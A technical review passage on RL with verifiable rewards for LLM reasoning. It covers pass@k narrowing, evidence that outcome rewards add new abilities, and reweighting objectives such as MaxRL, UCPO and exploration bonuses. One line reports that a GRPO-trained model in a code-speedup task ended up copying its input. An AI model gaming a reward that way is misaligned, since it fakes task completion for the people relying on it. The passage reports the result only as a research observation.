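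The argument has two weak points. First, it considers only how an update affects the problem that produced it, but practice on a solved problem may teach a method that works on an unsolved one. Second, eight rollouts only roughly measure what a model can solve. Yuan and colleagues calculate that a model with a pass@256 of 0.99 on a problem will produce no correct rollout in a group of eight 87% of the time. The model can therefore already solve many problems in the "unsolved" group, given more attempts.

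Their training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), allows for this uncertainty. It starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, updates that belief after seeing m correct rollouts out of n, and averages the value of further improvement over the result:

$$u(m) = k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

The method multiplies each problem's update by u(m), where m is the number of successes, and drops problems for which u(m) is very small. With n = 8 and k = 256, u is 8.73 for no successes and 0.27 for one, so almost all the weight would go to problems with no successes. Yuan and colleagues chose k = 16 for their main runs to balance accuracy on one attempt against coverage. The weights are then 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for zero, one, two and three successes, and the method drops problems with four or more.

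BBG builds on weighted REINFORCE (W-RF), which reduces the weight of correct responses to 0.3 and keeps the full weight of wrong ones. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent:

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
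| W-RF, stopped after 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided the loss at k = 256. On three of the benchmarks it only matched the base model's pass@256, and its ten-point gain on the AIME amounts to three more problems solved. Stopping W-RF early had much of the same effect without a new method. Yuan and colleagues ran each method once, and their two sets of results for W-RF differ by about a point in places, so the smaller differences between rows may be noise.

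### Gains hidden by losses

Yue and colleagues took the decline in pass@k at large k as evidence that RLVR adds no reasoning ability. Yuan and colleagues object that pass@k reflects both gains and losses, so it can fall while a model learns to solve new problems. They followed 976 problems from OlympiadBench, Minerva and the 2025 AIME through a standard run. The base model had solved 711 of them in 256 attempts. By the end, the trained model no longer solved 152 of those, but it solved 38 of the other 265. Gains peaked early, at 70 after two passes, and many didn't last.

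*RLoop* (2025) compares training checkpoints and reports the same pattern. The model kept learning to solve new problems throughout training, but it eventually forgot how to solve others just as fast, and sometimes faster.

The objection is logically sound, but the evidence for lasting gains in this run is thin. A problem that goes from no successes to one may only reflect luck in sampling. Yuan and colleagues therefore counted the changes backed by at least five correct responses, which would all come from a given model by chance only about 3% of the time. Of the 152 losses, 32 met this standard, compared with 3 of the 38 gains. Even if all 976 problems had the success rate most likely to produce such changes by luck, there would be only about nine in each direction, so the losses clearly exceed what luck would produce, but the three gains could be due to it. Even a real gain may not be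 a new ability, because the base model may solve the problem too rarely for 256 attempts to show it.

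## Evidence that training on final answers can add abilities

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed 256 times in a row, researchers may disagree about whether the ability is new or an old one that has become easier to sample. They may agree on every measurement and disagree only about the meaning of "new", which researchers use in three ways.

### What counts as new

Under the strictest definition, an ability is new only if the base model had exactly zero chance of success. Almost nothing could meet this standard, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. Training a model to imitate an expert's solutions wouldn't meet it either, so this failure isn't specific to RLVR.

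A more practical definition requires the base model's success rate to be too small to sample, rather than zero. The trained model then has a new ability if it solves a problem in a few attempts and the base model fails in very many. The result depends on how many attempts the base model gets, and even a long run of failures doesn't rule out a small success rate. If a model fails K times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/K). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at 1.16% for K = 256.

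Other researchers look for new combinations of skills that the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that systematically combines existing capabilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. They take this idea from research on how people acquire cognitive skills.

Suppose a model can carry out each of two operations correctly 90% of the time, but applies one to the result of the other in only one of every thousand attempts. Its success rate on problems that need both is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.00081. If training makes it chain the operations every time, the rate rises to 0.81. On the strict reading, nothing new has appeared. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 19% of these problems, so the ability would look mostly new, but with 10,000 attempts it would solve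 nearly all of them. Someone interested in how models combine skills would probably call the reliable chaining a new skill, even though the base model had occasionally done it by luck.

It can be true of the same run both that training only reweights what the base model could already do and that it adds abilities. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the solution in 36% of attempts. Training has less than doubled the success rate on each step, but the model now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before.

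### The price of a first success

All this assumes that training can find the solution to begin with, since the rewards give GRPO no signal when every rollout fails. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p rollouts on average before its first success. Cai and colleagues also work out how often a group of G rollouts contains both a success and a failure:

$$q_G(p) = 1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

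For small p this is roughly Gp, so a problem that the base model solves a tenth as often gives a useful group about a tenth as often. At 768 rollouts per training step, the first success takes about 1,300 steps if the success rate is one in a million, and about 1.3 million steps if it is one in a billion.

The number of attempts a model needs to learn from final-answer rewards depends on the base model's coverage, meaning the probability it gives to correct solutions, and can rise exponentially with the length of the solution. If a problem needs six steps and the model finds each with probability 1/10, the first full success takes a million attempts on average. If a reward for each step let the model learn the steps one at a time, finding all six would take about 60 attempts, plus the practice needed to make each step reliable.

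This calculation treats the problem in isolation. Because a network uses the same weights for every problem, success on easier problems can raise p on a hard one before the model has ever solved it. The limit therefore applies to the whole training set. The model has to earn a reward on some problem in it, and what it learns from that has to carry over to others. The studies that report new abilities differ most in the source of this first reward.

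### Longer training and more rollouts

The NVIDIA researchers who developed ProRL argued that RLVR had looked limited partly because most training runs were too short. They reported that longer training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) states that the clearest gains came on puzzles made from letters on a grid, which the base model handled poorly. Later counts over broader sets of problems found that ProRL had lost more solvable problems than it had gained.

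NVIDIA described its training recipe in a separate report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. Whenever scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers could reset the reference model in the KL penalty to a recent copy of the trained model and restart the optimizer. After a reset, the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards its starting point. When they extended the first run without a reset, its scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply.

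Some tasks gave partial credit, namely the puzzles, the instruction-following tasks, and the programming problems, where the reward depended on the fraction of test cases passed. A model that couldn't yet solve one of these problems could still learn which attempts came closer.

Average single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The last figure overstates the gain in reasoning because the base model kept putting its answers in a box when the instructions asked for special tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which *Scaling Up RL* attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. One would expect this if even partial credit came too rarely to guide training.

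In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a later ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512.

| Further training | Rollouts per problem | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL | 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
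| BroRL | 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Training with larger groups gave better results in less time, partly because it used the hardware more efficiently and produced almost twice as many rollouts per second. But the improvements are small, at most about two points over the starting model. They are also improvements in single-attempt scores, which can't show whether BroRL solves problems that ProRL never does. The two runs differed in the number of problems per step and the learning rate as well as group size.

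A solution with probability 0.001 per rollout appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts and 40% of groups of 512. If the model doesn't change between groups, 32 groups of 16 have the same 40% chance of containing it and use the same number of rollouts as one group of 512. Larger groups therefore don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to find a rare solution.

Liu and colleagues describe a different benefit of using many rollouts. They analyse one update to a single choice of token and show that it can lower the probability of correct tokens that no rollout contained. A token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to this effect on average, where N is the number of rollouts. At p = 0.05, that is about 0.001 for 16 rollouts and almost zero for 512. In their simulation, which had 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, every correct token gained probability when N was very large. This is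 a good argument that large groups of rollouts protect alternatives on the problem being trained on, but it doesn't cover the losses that updates on one problem cause on another.

### From no successes to nearly all

Sun and colleagues chose a task that their model could not already do. They created a small programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The prompt explains the language, which was new and so could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Programs can use only two kinds of component. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end.

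In the main set of problems, the program had to accept exactly those robots whose tape contained a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. These 12,800 failures are much stronger evidence than 128 failures on one problem would be, and they put the 95% upper limit on the model's average success rate at about 0.02%.

Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for programs that passed every test, made no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but that fraction levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit can probably mislead here, because a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests where the right answer is to accept.

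Sun and colleagues first warmed the model up with the partial-credit reward, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole test set. The researchers call this jump "grokking", a term for sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress.

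The number of attempts helps explain the long flat stretch. At 48 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, 450 steps produce about 346,000 rollouts. A success rate of one in 10,000 would be invisible on most charts, but it would produce about 35 correct programs for the model to learn from. The warm-up may only have needed to raise the success rate from negligible to very small.

Training on an easier set of problems could replace the partial credit, but the choice of problems mattered. After practice on basic tasks, one version of the model trained on recognizing colour patterns, and another trained on treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two tasks were about equally hard. The version trained on patterns then mastered the target problems almost completely, while the other kept scoring low. On a harder set of problems, even the warm-up failed. Partial credit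 rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Of these studies, this one gives the clearest case for a new ability in the practical sense. The model solved test problems it had not seen before, so it had learned a procedure for the whole family of problems rather than a list of answers. But it learned this only with a graded reward or a well-chosen sequence of tasks, and it learned nothing from the usual all-or-nothing reward alone.

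### Putting known skills together

To study whether a model can learn to combine functions, Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function did by imitating its own correct solutions, written while it could see the definitions. After that, it could no longer see the definitions. In the second stage, the model trained with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, either on single functions or on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). The tests used functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage.

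Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though the model had never trained on chains that long.

As a control, the researchers used rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model to imitate its own correct responses. Trained on the same pairs, the RFT model reached 15% accuracy on new pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for GRPO. The pairs alone were therefore not enough, and the training method made a large difference.

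Learning to chain functions explains this pattern better than learning the individual functions better. But the model was still far from chaining them perfectly. A model that did so and applied each function correctly 90% of the time would solve about 73% of chains of three and 66% of chains of four, assuming independent errors.

The base model might still be able to solve these problems with repeated sampling, because an average accuracy of 5% could mean that it solves a few problems often or every problem rarely. If every problem had a 5% success rate, 64 attempts at each would solve 96% of them. A 2025 blog post of the same title, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that more samples closed the gap between the base and trained models on single functions and partly closed it on pairs. On chains of three or more, the trained model kept a significant lead even with many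 samples. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide such gains because the base model can already solve most of their problems.

Other studies disagree about when RLVR can teach composition. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the string functions and also found that RL after supervised training substantially improved accuracy at different chain lengths. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each but usually failed on problems that needed both.

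Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained Qwen3-4B on separate features such as gravity, moving containers and multiple balls, using only the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate on several combinations of these features that it had never practised rose from near zero to 60–70%. They suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can often merge two modules, whereas a mathematics problem may need a new line of argument. The trained model still scored near zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

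*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the supervised training before RL included some two-part problems, RL on problems with three to five parts produced substantial gains. Without any two-part examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

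The difficulty of getting a first success may explain much of this disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could sometimes solve from the start. A model that seldom chains even two calculations will almost never complete three to five, so RL on the longer problems has hardly any successes to reinforce. If so, the two-part examples mattered because they enabled the model to solve some of the longer problems. Running RL on two-part problems first, with no supervised examples of composition, would test this explanation.

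This can't explain every negative result. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) studied programs built from a fixed set of operations, using four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. It found that supervised training on a handful of examples could teach the models to compose operations, provided the examples couldn't be solved by a shortcut that avoided composition. RL then maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions, whereas *Select and Improve* found that RL could.

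### How a model learns a shortcut

In most of these experiments, researchers infer a new strategy from a higher score. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, instead built a task in which a program could classify every step. They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model reduces "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Pretraining contained only single-rule steps like these, including steps in the opposite direction.

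In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, and it earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended with that letter. It could write at most 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution by single steps fit within this limit. At difficulty 2, it was one step too long, and each further level added another step. The first rewards came mainly from the difficulty-1 problems, which made up 60% of the training set. Before RL, the model could solve about half of such problems within 64 attempts.

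With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 3 of 16 test problems at difficulty 2, 1 of 16 at difficulty 3 and none of the 32 at difficulties 4 and 5. Abdulsalam and colleagues report that after GRPO, the model reliably solved the hard problems within 16 attempts.

The trained model managed this by taking several steps at once. It either combined sequential steps, for example replacing "bae" with "a" directly, or carried out two unrelated reductions in one move. These combined steps started to become common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about 12,500 the sequential kind outnumbered single steps. The model also reused the combinations it had found, so its higher scores didn't depend on finding a shortcut by luck on each problem.

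RFT learned faster at first and then stopped improving. It also tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar. The reason lies in how the two methods use failures. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group succeed, and a certain rewrite appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all rollouts that contain the rewrite gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

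GRPO therefore encourages a rewrite if it is more common among successes than among failures. In a group of 16 with 4 successes, an invalid rewrite might appear in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The bracket is then 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages the rewrite. RFT discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes in full, so half of its examples teach the invalid rewrite.

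The token limit complicates the claim that RL extended what the model could solve, because with more tokens the original model might have solved the harder problems one step at a time. It lacked a shorter procedure, and whether learning one counts as a new ability depends on whether one treats the limit as part of the task. If combining known steps into new ones counts as a new ability, the evidence is strong, because the pretraining data contained no combined steps and the researchers could check every one that the model used. How readily these combined steps emerged also depended on how pretraining had organized single steps into longer reductions.

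Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a much larger pretrained model. When simplifying Boolean circuits, GRPO training enabled Qwen3-4B to find valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. Some of the shortcuts carried over to a type of problem that training had never required.

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) reached the more sceptical conclusion that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing pathways and does not build entirely new ones. They compared which attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, were active in reasoning before and after training. With SFT, many additional heads became active and stayed active. With GRPO, relatively few did, and which ones were active changed as the reward fluctuated.

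Their method doesn't identify the important heads very precisely. When they disabled the supposed reasoning heads in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Even if GRPO reuses existing pathways, it could still combine them in new ways. The shortcuts in the rewriting task, for example, were made entirely from steps the model already knew.

### A few solutions from a teacher

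If a model never solves a problem by itself, a stronger model can show it how. Cai and colleagues used this to supply the first reward in a three-round procedure. In each round, they sampled the current student model up to 256 times on every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote structured solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the student solved very rarely or not at all. The student imitated these solutions and then trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough that it could already solve. Cai and colleagues cite *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), which also emphasizes training at the edge of a model's competence.

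With the full procedure, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, while with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. But Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full procedure. They don't include a model trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions, so the results don't show how much the RL contributed. This is a serious gap because imitation often widens coverage by itself.

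The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 15.2% of MATH-500. Park and colleagues, using a limit of 32,000 tokens, measured 30% on the same AIME for an earlier DeepSeek model less than a fifth of its size. The evaluation probably cut off or misread many of the larger model's answers, in which case some of the improvement may come from learning to finish before the cutoff. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported percentages imply that the base model left 53 test problems unsolved, but a separate count gives 86.

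Ordinary RLVR sometimes did well without a teacher. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three benchmarks, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, and beat the curriculum on two. This suggests that outcome rewards alone can widen coverage on ordinary mathematics problems, but the same doubt applies because this base model also started from implausibly low scores.

### Proofs from frontier models

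The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP that month. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result is new mathematics, so AI systems can do more than repeat arguments from their training data.

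The proofs are much weaker evidence about outcome rewards. A frontier system's success may come from pretraining, imitation of worked solutions, several kinds of RL, or the software that lets it plan, run many attempts and check them. A large search can also turn a rare success into a reliable one. If a model finds a key lemma once in 100,000 attempts and a checker recognizes it, a million attempts will almost certainly produce it, whether or not RLVR raised the chance of finding it on each attempt.

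To isolate what outcome rewards contributed, a laboratory would have to give the model from just before RLVR the same tools and number of attempts as the final model. If the earlier model then failed, RLVR would have added an ability in the practical sense. If it succeeded but needed much more compute, RLVR would have made the proof easier to find, which could still determine whether anyone finds it.

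## Training objectives that give rare answers and rare successes more weight

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so a solution the model has never found before gets no more weight than one it finds all the time. Researchers have tried to fix this by giving more weight to problems the model rarely solves, final answers it has rarely tried, or correct solutions it rarely uses. A method that reduces narrowing at one of these levels can leave it unchanged at another.

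### Training on pass@k

Zhipeng Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k training in August 2025. It scores rollouts in sets of k, and a set gets a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct response. For a problem with success rate p, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, the multiplier is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and 0.06 at 50%. Yuan and colleagues used the same quantity to argue that easy problems have almost no coverage left to gain.

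The effect is easy to see in a single group. Suppose c of N rollouts are correct. Every set that includes a given correct rollout earns 1, while a set that includes a given wrong rollout earns 1 only if some other member is correct. A correct rollout's lead over a wrong one is therefore the chance that the other k − 1 members are all wrong:

$$\frac{\binom{N-c-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}$$

With 8 rollouts and k = 4, a correct rollout's lead over an incorrect one is 0.57 when one rollout is correct, 0.29 when two are, and 0.03 when four are. The lead is zero when five or more are correct, because every set of four then contains a success. The objective therefore doesn't train the model to go from five correct rollouts to eight.

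Pass@k training lowered accuracy on the first try, as one would expect, when Lochab and colleagues ran it as a baseline. Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 percentage points lower than with GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher. The inventors of pass@k training might have tuned it better than Lochab and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own method.

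### Maximum likelihood as a mixture of every k

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a k. Their method, MaxRL, maximizes the logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself, as supervised training does when it maximizes the log-probability of the right label. The logarithm turns out to contain pass@k for every k. Its standard series is

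$$\log p = \log\big(1-(1-p)\big) = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. So

$$\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{pass@}k - 1}{k}$$

Taking the gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient of p by 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which adds up to 1/p. Maximizing the expected reward keeps only the leading 1, the term for k = 1. The table shows how strongly each objective weights a small gain in a problem's success rate:

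| Objective | At 1% success | At 10% | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | almost 0 |
| GRPO | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 10 |
| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.01 |

The weight GRPO gives a problem rises again when the model almost always solves it. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the drop in pass@k when a training set contains many easy problems, but they leave the question open.

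MaxRL needs very little new code. Let S_i be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, and let K of the N rollouts be correct. The simplest policy-gradient update adds up S_i over the correct rollouts and divides by N, the number of all rollouts. MaxRL divides by K instead:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}} S_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}} S_i$$

This works because the average of S over successful responses equals the gradient of log p in expectation. A group with no successes contributes nothing, so the expected update is the gradient of log p times the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^N. This product equals the first N terms of the series above. Increasing the number of rollouts therefore changes the objective, whereas in ordinary RL it only reduces noise.

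The working version also subtracts the group's mean reward, which gives an advantage of (r_i − mean)/mean. The only change to GRPO's code is to divide by the mean instead of the standard deviation. With 2 of 8 rollouts correct, each correct one gets +3 and each wrong one −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. With 7 of 8 correct, the values are +0.14 and −1, compared with +0.38 and −2.65 under GRPO.

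MaxRL's weight of 100 in the table is a theoretical limit that no ordinary run reaches. With 16 rollouts and a success rate of 1%, the working version of MaxRL has an average weight of about 14, while GRPO's is about 3.7 rather than its theoretical 10. MaxRL therefore gives such a problem nearly four times as much weight as GRPO does, rather than the ten times implied by the theoretical weights. With 128 rollouts, MaxRL's weight would be about 72.

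### What the extra weight achieves

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible. With enough rollouts, MaxRL nearly matched exact training, while the simpler update made no real progress from a low starting accuracy. They then trained a network of about 3 million parameters on a million computer-generated mazes. MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze beat GRPO with 128 at every k they tested.

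In one experiment, a model with 360 million parameters was trained on grade-school word problems for up to 50 passes through the same data. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and kept improving. Its pass@k stayed above the base model's for much of the run, while GRPO's fell far below. Experiments with larger models trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. At large k, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct responses, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate.

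Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested nearly the same rule in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They also divide by the group's mean reward, but they keep groups with no success and give every wrong rollout in them an advantage of −1. Tajwar and colleagues found that dropping those groups worked better. On arithmetic puzzles that a 3-billion-parameter base model initially solved only 2.5% of the time, pass@1 rose to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. The gap appeared only after 150 to 200 steps, when most of the remaining problems were hard. A variant that raised the weight of both hard and easy problems did no better than GRPO, so lowering the weight of easy problems seems to matter as much as raising the weight of hard ones.

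Heckel and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the weightings on two models that had already learned to reason through supervised training. Those models started RL at success rates of 30% and 40%, where the weightings differ much less. Most of the public reasoning models in the dispute over crossovers started from models like these. Heckel and colleagues judged their runs by pass@1, so their results don't test the claim about large k.

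There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that 1/p is the best weight. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard problems even more. Which γ improves a model fastest depends on how improvement is measured, on how easily each problem's success rate changes, and on noise. The noise is easy to underestimate. Under MaxRL, a group with one success in 16 pushes the model towards its successful responses with the same total strength as a group with 15, but all of that push comes from a single response, which gets an advantage of +15, against +3.9 under GRPO. MaxRL reinforces that response just as strongly if it reached the right answer by a lucky guess.

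MaxRL as described needs a reward of 1 or 0. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MaxRL, extends it to graded rewards. The method treats every reward level as a separate pass mark and divides the credit for each level equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four programs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. All four share the credit for levels up to 0.2, the top three share the credit from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best program gets all the credit from 0.5 to 0.9. Their weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55, so the best program gets almost four times the weight of the next best for less than twice the score. In a task of speeding up code, the model trained with GRPO ended up copying its input, while the best of 1,024 programs from the new method ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

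### Bonuses for rarely tried answers

A higher weight on rare successes is useless until there is a success. Song and colleagues therefore reward the search itself, by adapting the bandit bonus to final answers. They count how often the model has given answer a to problem x during training, N(x, a), and add a multiple of

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

An answer that has appeared once gets a bonus of 1, and one that has appeared 100 times gets 0.1. The update excludes the tokens of the final answer, because otherwise the model could get the bonus by writing an unusual number at the end of its usual reasoning.

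During training, the plain bonus worked as intended, and the model solved more problems and tried more answers on those it had not yet solved. On test problems, though, the bonus clearly improved results only for the Llama model trained on the easy set. Song and colleagues suggest that the gains were limited because the bonus, which is always positive, keeps reinforcing answers that the checker has already rejected.

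They then subtracted a baseline from the bonus, so that it can become a penalty. In one version the baseline is the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group, and in the version that did best it is a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a bonus if it has appeared fewer than four times and a penalty if it has appeared more than four times. Groups in which every rollout is correct get no bonus, since the rule would otherwise penalize the right answer for being common. Both versions improved test results for both models, and the constant version still solved more training problems than GRPO.

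The reason the baseline helps is unclear. Song and colleagues note that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update, so the benefit must come from how individual, noisy updates behave or from the special treatment of all-correct groups. Their explanation about wrong answers may be right, but the comparison between versions doesn't establish it.

Neither version requires the model's answers to vary at any one point in training. To encourage that variety, Song and colleagues penalize repeated answers within a group of n rollouts. Each rollout's reward drops by 1/n for every other rollout in the group that gives the same answer. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and the other three all differ, each of the five loses 4/8 and the rest lose nothing. A model trained with this penalty tried fewer new answers over the whole run than one trained with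 the count-based bonus, but at the end it usually had higher pass@k at the larger values of k tested (up to 32). Rewarding unique answers instead of penalizing repeated ones brought no meaningful improvement.

Almost all of the added variety was on unsolved problems, where eight samples contained 5.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO. On solved problems, both models gave about 2.3. More exploration is sensible on unsolved problems, but a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so this training method can't distinguish between two correct approaches or protect one of them.

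### Weighting the solutions within a problem

The same limitation applies to MaxRL. It can give a hard problem 14 times the weight that expected-reward training does, but all the correct rollouts in the group still get the same advantage. In the softmax model, MaxRL therefore changes only how fast a common path takes over on a given problem. It slows this on nearly solved problems but doesn't favour the rarer path.

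On ModeBench, D'Aliberti and colleagues found narrowing in 14 of 15 comparisons. Five of the 15 used MaxRL, one in each domain, so MaxRL narrowed the model's solutions in at least four of the five domains. This is compatible with MaxRL's good pass@k, because pass@k requires only one working solution per problem.

Two other methods do change the weights among correct solutions. Inverse-probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each rollout's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome, then runs GRPO as usual. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, leaves the wrong rollouts alone and redistributes the total advantage of the correct ones. If n rollouts are correct, rollout i receives the share

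$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where q̂_i is the model's probability for that response relative to the other correct ones, and τ sets how strongly the method favours rare responses. At τ = 0, this is GRPO.

Suppose a model produces 8 rollouts for a graph-colouring problem. Three give valid colouring A, one gives valid colouring B, and four are wrong. For UCPO, we assume that the model's probabilities for A and B are also in a 3 to 1 ratio, and we use τ = 0.5 for illustration.

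| Rule | Each A rollout | The B rollout | Each wrong rollout | Total for A : total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 3 : 1 |
| MaxRL | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 3 : 1 |
| UCPO | +0.83 | +1.50 | −1.00 | 5 : 3 |
| Inverse-probability scaling | +0.26 | +2.32 | −0.77 | 1 : 3 |

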